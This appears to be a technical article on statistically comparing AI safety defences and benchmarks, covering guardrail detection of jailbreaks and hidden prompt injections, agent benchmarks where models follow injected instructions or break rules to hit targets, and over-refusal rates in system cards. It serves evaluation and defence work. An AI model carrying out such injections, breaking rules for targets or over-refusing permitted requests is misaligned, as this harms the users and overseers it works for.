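Llama Guard's detection rate is 60.7 percentage points higher than Prompt Guard's on plain harmful requests and 19.6 points lower on jailbreaks. If a share w of the harmful prompts are plain requests and the rest are jailbreaks, Prompt Guard detects 48.5 − 11.8w per cent of them and Llama Guard detects 28.9 + 68.5w per cent. The two rates are equal at w ≈ 0.24, so Llama Guard detects more once plain requests exceed about 24 per cent of the mix.

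| Share of plain requests | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 36% |
| 23% | 46% | 45% |
| 50% | 43% | 63% |
| 90% | 38% | 91% |

The 23% row is close to the mix in Fomin's collection, which has 920 plain requests and about 3,030 harmful jailbreak prompts. An evaluator who pooled those prompts would find the guardrails almost tied, although they differ greatly on both types. Leaving out AdvBench would put Prompt Guard 10 points ahead.

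Chance can't explain the interaction. If every prompt is independent, the guardrails' four detection rates each have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points or less, and the crossover lies between about 22% and 27%. But each prompt type comes from only two datasets, and these can differ greatly, as the probe's earlier results on AdvBench and HarmBench showed. The 24% figure therefore describes these four datasets better than it describes plain requests and jailbreaks in general.

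Llama Guard also has a higher FPR than Prompt Guard, so the comparison favours it. Lowering Prompt Guard's threshold until it too flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts would raise its detection rates, or at least not lower them, and move the crossover upwards. Calculating the size of this shift would require Prompt Guard's scores, but the probe's results suggest it could be large. Between the two thresholds, the probe's detection rate rose by 18 percentage points on plain requests and 35 on jailbreaks. If Prompt Guard gained as much, Llama Guard would lead only when plain requests made up more than 56% of the mix.

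The ranking of defences can still depend on the prompt set when their false positive rates (FPRs) are matched. At an FPR of 0.4%, the probe beats Prompt Guard on plain requests but loses to it on jailbreaks. At 3.0%, the probe loses to Llama Guard on plain requests but beats it on jailbreaks.

As with MTK and GradSafe, comparing defences at different FPRs can make the wrong one look better. Fomin also used Llama 3.1 8B as a guardrail with four sets of instructions. When told to act as a security analyst, it detected 93% of hidden injections, more than the probe's 68.2%. But it also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.4% for the probe. With three worked examples in its instructions, its FPR was 3.5%, close to the probe's, but it detected only 46.0% of the injections.

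### Testing each pair of defences

The evaluator first makes a table of defences by prompt type, like the one above, with the number of prompts and an interval for every rate. The table shows which pairs of defences might change rank and whether any type has too few prompts to tell. If the order differs between two benchmarks, the evaluator can recalculate both averages with the same weight for each type. If the reversal then disappears, it came from the different mix of prompt types in each benchmark. If the order still differs within a single type, the cause is either chance or another difference between the benchmarks, such as prompt source, prompt length or the judge.

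McNemar's test can then compare two defences when each request has one verdict. A paired bootstrap also works when a request appears in several versions:

1. Within one prompt type, draw requests at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Keep both defences' verdicts on every version of each request drawn.
2. Subtract B's failure rate from A's.
3. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

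The evidence for a reversal is strong if the interval lies entirely above zero for one prompt type and entirely below zero for another. If A is significantly better on plain requests and the interval for jailbreaks runs from −4 to +6 points, A's advantage may be smaller on jailbreaks, but the interval doesn't show that B is ahead.

The method assumes that the requests are an independent random sample of their type. It also gives an interval of zero width if neither defence failed on any request, as the simple interval described earlier does for a single defence with no failures.

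Testing many pairs will turn up false differences. Five defences make ten pairs, so comparing them on four prompt types requires 40 intervals, and about two of these would exclude zero by chance if all five defences were equally good. Holm's correction limits the chance of reporting any false difference. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 40, the second with 0.05 ÷ 39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

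### Kendall's tau and W

Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. For every pair of defences, the evaluator checks whether both prompt sets put them in the same order. Then

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs.

Four defences form six pairs, so two rankings that disagree on one pair have a Kendall's tau of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties.

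With only four or five defences, a high tau is weak evidence that two prompt sets agree, and a low tau is no evidence that they disagree. Four defences can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly and the same chance of being exact reverses. Even perfect agreement therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2 ÷ 24, or 0.08. With five defences, perfect agreement has a p-value of 0.02, but swapping one adjacent pair raises it to 0.08.

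Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between defences' ASRs. Swapping two defences with ASRs of 10.0% and 10.1% lowers tau by as much as swapping two with 1% and 60%, so several near-ties can make the rankings from two prompt sets look contradictory.

Kendall's W extends the idea to several prompt sets. Each set ranks the defences, and the evaluator adds up each defence's ranks. If the sets agree, the best defence gets a very low total and the worst a very high one. If they don't, the totals are similar. For m prompt sets and k defences without ties,

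W = 12S ÷ (m² × (k³ − k)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal. Unrelated rankings don't average 0, however, but 1 ÷ m, so a W of 0.25 among four sets is what chance would produce.

The p-values for tau and W are calculated by assuming that each ranking is in random order, and they don't account for uncertainty in the ASRs that produced the rankings. An evaluator can account for this uncertainty by recalculating tau or W in every bootstrap resample.

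### Regression with an interaction term

Regression tests for an interaction using all the prompts at once. For two defences and two prompt types, a logistic regression models the probability p that a defence detects a prompt as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × defence + c × type + d × defence × type.

For the guardrails above, "defence" is 1 for Llama Guard and 0 for Prompt Guard, and "type" is 1 for plain requests and 0 for jailbreaks. Then b is Llama Guard's lead on jailbreaks, in log-odds, and b + d is its lead on plain requests. Fomin's rates give b = −0.84 and d = 5.01, so b + d = 4.17. The two leads have opposite signs, so the ranking reverses, with Prompt Guard ahead on jailbreaks and Llama Guard ahead on plain requests.

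A significant d doesn't by itself show a reversal. If A fails on 5% of plain requests and 20% of jailbreaks, and B fails on 10% and 50%, the gap is wider for jailbreaks, so there is an interaction, but A is better on both. An interaction can also depend on the scale, because the gap between two defences might grow in percentage points but stay constant in log-odds. If the gap changes sign between prompt sets, it does so on both scales.

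The simplest version of the model treats verdicts as independent. When the same request appears under several defences or in several forms, the evaluator should add a random effect for the request, to allow for some requests being harder than others. To generalise to new datasets of the same type, the model also needs a random effect for each dataset and another for how the gap between defences varies across datasets. Two datasets per type are too few to estimate these well. If a defence catches every prompt of one type, the estimate of d becomes infinite, and the evaluator has to use penalised regression or rely on the table.

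### Four benchmarks for AI agents

Most published studies of rankings across benchmarks compare models rather than defences. Models differ in capability as well as safety, so the results may not apply to comparisons of several defences on one model. The studies still show how the tests behave on real data.

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether the agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. This table gives the unsafe scores for four of the models.

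| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94 for the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks, and conclude that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. No pair of benchmarks correlated significantly after Holm's correction.

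W summarises these data poorly because ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent. Those ten are tied, and Grok ranks last because of one failure in 50 samples. AgentHarm also used 50 samples per model, too few to distinguish a score of 4% from one of 12%. Ranking the 11 models from the published scores, with tied models sharing their average rank and the usual correction for ties, gives a W of about 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67. The published 0.10 may come from a different treatment of ties. Both values are below the 0.25 expected from unrelated rankings, so there is still no evidence that the rankings agree.

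Comparing individual models gives stronger evidence. Grok is far less safe than Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm but far safer on AgentDojo, and the 95% intervals are far from overlapping on either. This is a real reversal that W would not have shown.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Rank correlations can be unreliable when they are based on few models, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. Across seven models, the rank correlation between safety on AgentHarm and specificity on R-Judge (the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe) was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

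A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate this strongly about as often. The original correlation of −0.64 has a p-value of about 0.12, so it was not strong evidence.

With only 18 models, a correlation of 0.02 has a 95% interval from about −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out one developer's models could move the estimate anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. Wang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the two scores are unrelated. More prompts would not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of models. Likewise, a study of five defences on 10,000 prompts can rank those five precisely and still provide little evidence about whether two benchmarks would agree on other defences.

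The metric also affected the ranking on R-Judge. A model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

### Old prompts against new ones

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts and compared the resulting model rankings with those of aiXamine, an existing leaderboard with fixed tests. On over-refusal the rankings were similar, with a tau of 0.65. They report a maximum shift of seven places in the text, apparently among 20 models, but GPT-4o falls ten places in their table of 24 models. On safety the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a tau of −0.02, and one model in the table rises 19 places.

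The safety score on aiXamine is the average of nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two run its output through classifiers that detect offensive or harmful text. The average of the seven refusal tests had a tau of 0.67 with the new safety ranking, while the two moderation tests had a tau of −0.12. Deniz and colleagues use the term "construct mixing" for combining tests of different things in one average.

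Two of the nine tests could affect the ranking so much because their scores vary widely, while the whole leaderboard spans only 14 points on safety. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, which refused 98% to 99% of the new harmful prompts, scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests. That result alone lowers a nine-test average by more than six points. Deniz and colleagues say the score is low because models that refuse produce little text for the classifier to examine, but this is puzzling, since a classifier should have less reason to flag a refusal.

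The positions of individual models are also uncertain. Gemma 3 27B has a safety rate of 85.5% in one table and 13.5% in another, apparently from the same judge. The selection procedure favoured prompts on which models disagreed, which widens the gaps between models. The difference between a tau of 0.67 and one near zero is large enough to take seriously, but the exact number of places a model gained or lost is not reliable.

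### Whether disagreement means error

When two benchmarks rank models differently, one of them may be inaccurate, or both may be accurate measurements of different things. Reliability helps to separate these explanations. An evaluator splits a benchmark's prompts at random into two halves, ranks the models on each half, and uses the correlation between the halves to estimate the reliability of the full benchmark. Random error in the scores weakens a correlation between two benchmarks roughly as follows:

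observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. Wang and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.99 for specificity on R-Judge and 0.96 for AgentHarm. The square root is then 0.97, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.49. Too few test items can't explain why the observed correlation was close to zero.

Benchmark rankings also agree much more closely when the benchmarks measure the same behaviour. In AgentDojo, the taus between rankings from four simulated workplaces ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Deniz and colleagues generated their safety set three times and got an average tau of 0.93 between the versions. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test using StrongREJECT prompts, both of which measure harmful compliance. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72, though with a wide interval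 of 0.17 to 0.97.

Most of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore probably comes from differences in what they measure. Error still matters, particularly the kind that split-half reliability doesn't detect, such as a judge misreading one model's style on both halves of the prompts. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may be why Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the study, had the best score on it.

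If Llama Guard does better on a set of plain requests and Prompt Guard does better on a set of jailbreaks, both results can be correct. An evaluator should choose between the two benchmarks based on the kind of prompt the service is likely to receive.

### Combining results into one score

Developers often still want a single number. In this invented example, three ways of calculating one each lead to a different choice of defence. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs).

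| Prompt type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 12% | 1% |
| Role play | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Suffix | 3% | 13% | 2% |
| Translation | 39% | 14% | 58% |
| Equal-weight mean | **12%** | 13% | 16% |
| Worst type | 39% | **14%** | 58% |
| Average rank | 2.0 | 2.5 | **1.5** |

A weighted mean is the best choice for a service that knows its mix of prompts. Weighting all types equally is also a choice, and it rarely matches real use. If translated prompts made up 5% of harmful traffic and the other types were equally common, the means would be about 5% for A, 13% for B and 5% for C, so B would no longer be close to A. When the mix is uncertain, the evaluator can report the weight at which the order changes, such as the 24% for the two guardrails.

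Comparing defences by worst-type ASR makes sense when attackers can choose their method, because they will use whichever works best. But this measure ignores a defence's results on the other types and depends on which types the evaluator included. If translation were left out, B would have the highest worst-type ASR instead of the lowest.

Average rank has the weakest justification. C comes first because it beats A by one point on three types, although it is 19 points worse on the fourth. The result also depends on which other defences are in the study. Suppose the evaluator adds three defences that do worse than A, B and C on the first three types but fall between A and C on translation. C's average rank goes from 1.5 to 2.25 while A's stays at 2.0, so A now ranks ahead of C even though neither defence's ASRs have changed.

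An evaluator can also decline to give a single score. If one defence is better on every prompt type, any weighted mean will favour it. If not, the choice depends on the service. For example, A may be better for a service with few translated prompts and B for one with many. In either case, over-refusal needs its own figure, since averaging it with ASR hides which error a defence makes. Deniz and colleagues found an example in HELM Safety, a leaderboard that includes XSTest in its safety average. Across ten models, XSTest scores had a tau of −0.51 with their new safety ranking, while HarmBench scores had a tau of +0.64.

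### Auditing claims in system cards

Developers usually make such comparisons in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic writes that the model kept high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests, with "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model". It describes Opus 5's overall performance in these evaluations as comparable to that of Opus 4.8. (The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmless answer, or 100% minus the ASR.)

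These sentences give no rates, prompt counts or intervals, so a reader has to look for them in the detailed results. Figures from earlier Claude models show how many prompts such a comparison would need. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports overall harmless response rates of 98.76% for Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Opus 4, and presents the difference as showing that the newer model refuses more reliably. An unpaired test would find this difference significant if each model had answered about 670 or more independent prompts.

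Ranking models on over-refusal takes many more prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes refusal rates on benign requests of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Without pairing, detecting the gap between 0.23% and 0.05% with 80% power takes about 6,800 prompts per model, and detecting the gap between 0.23% and 0.13% takes about 28,000. If recent models all have rates this low, being "among the lowest" may mean very little. The test of harmful requests can hardly rank newer models either, since Opus 4.5 scores 99.78% on it and the commentary calls it saturated.

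The claim that Opus 5 is comparable to Opus 4.8 needs a different test, in which the interval for the difference has to be narrow. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small prompt set would produce that result for almost any two models. If both models have harmless response rates of 99%, narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either way takes about 3,000 prompts per model.

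A reader should also check whether the prompt types stayed the same between cards. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. It also lists changes to the evaluation since earlier cards, including a new category for illegal and controlled substances. If the figure for Opus 4.6 came from the old categories, the new one could account for the whole fall. This would happen, for example, if the new category made up a tenth of the prompts and Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to about 86% of those. If Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 on the new set, the change in prompts cannot explain the fall. The results by category would show where the models differ.

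Single-turn requests also don't show how a model ranks on jailbreaks, as Llama Guard's figures of 97.4% and 28.9% illustrate. The comparison with "any recent model" raises a similar problem for over-refusal, because the ranking on Anthropic's benign requests may not hold on XSTest or OR-Bench, which rank models very differently from each other.

Anthropic reports more mixed results in other cards, including the June 2026 card for Sonnet 5. On cybersecurity test cases for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses harmless requests more often. The ranking of the two models therefore reverses between the malicious and the harmless requests.

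The ranking can also depend on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model's safeguards, which include classifiers, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than Opus 5's. A comparison of over-refusal with the classifiers switched off would miss the requests they block, so a developer choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 needs results from the systems as users receive them.
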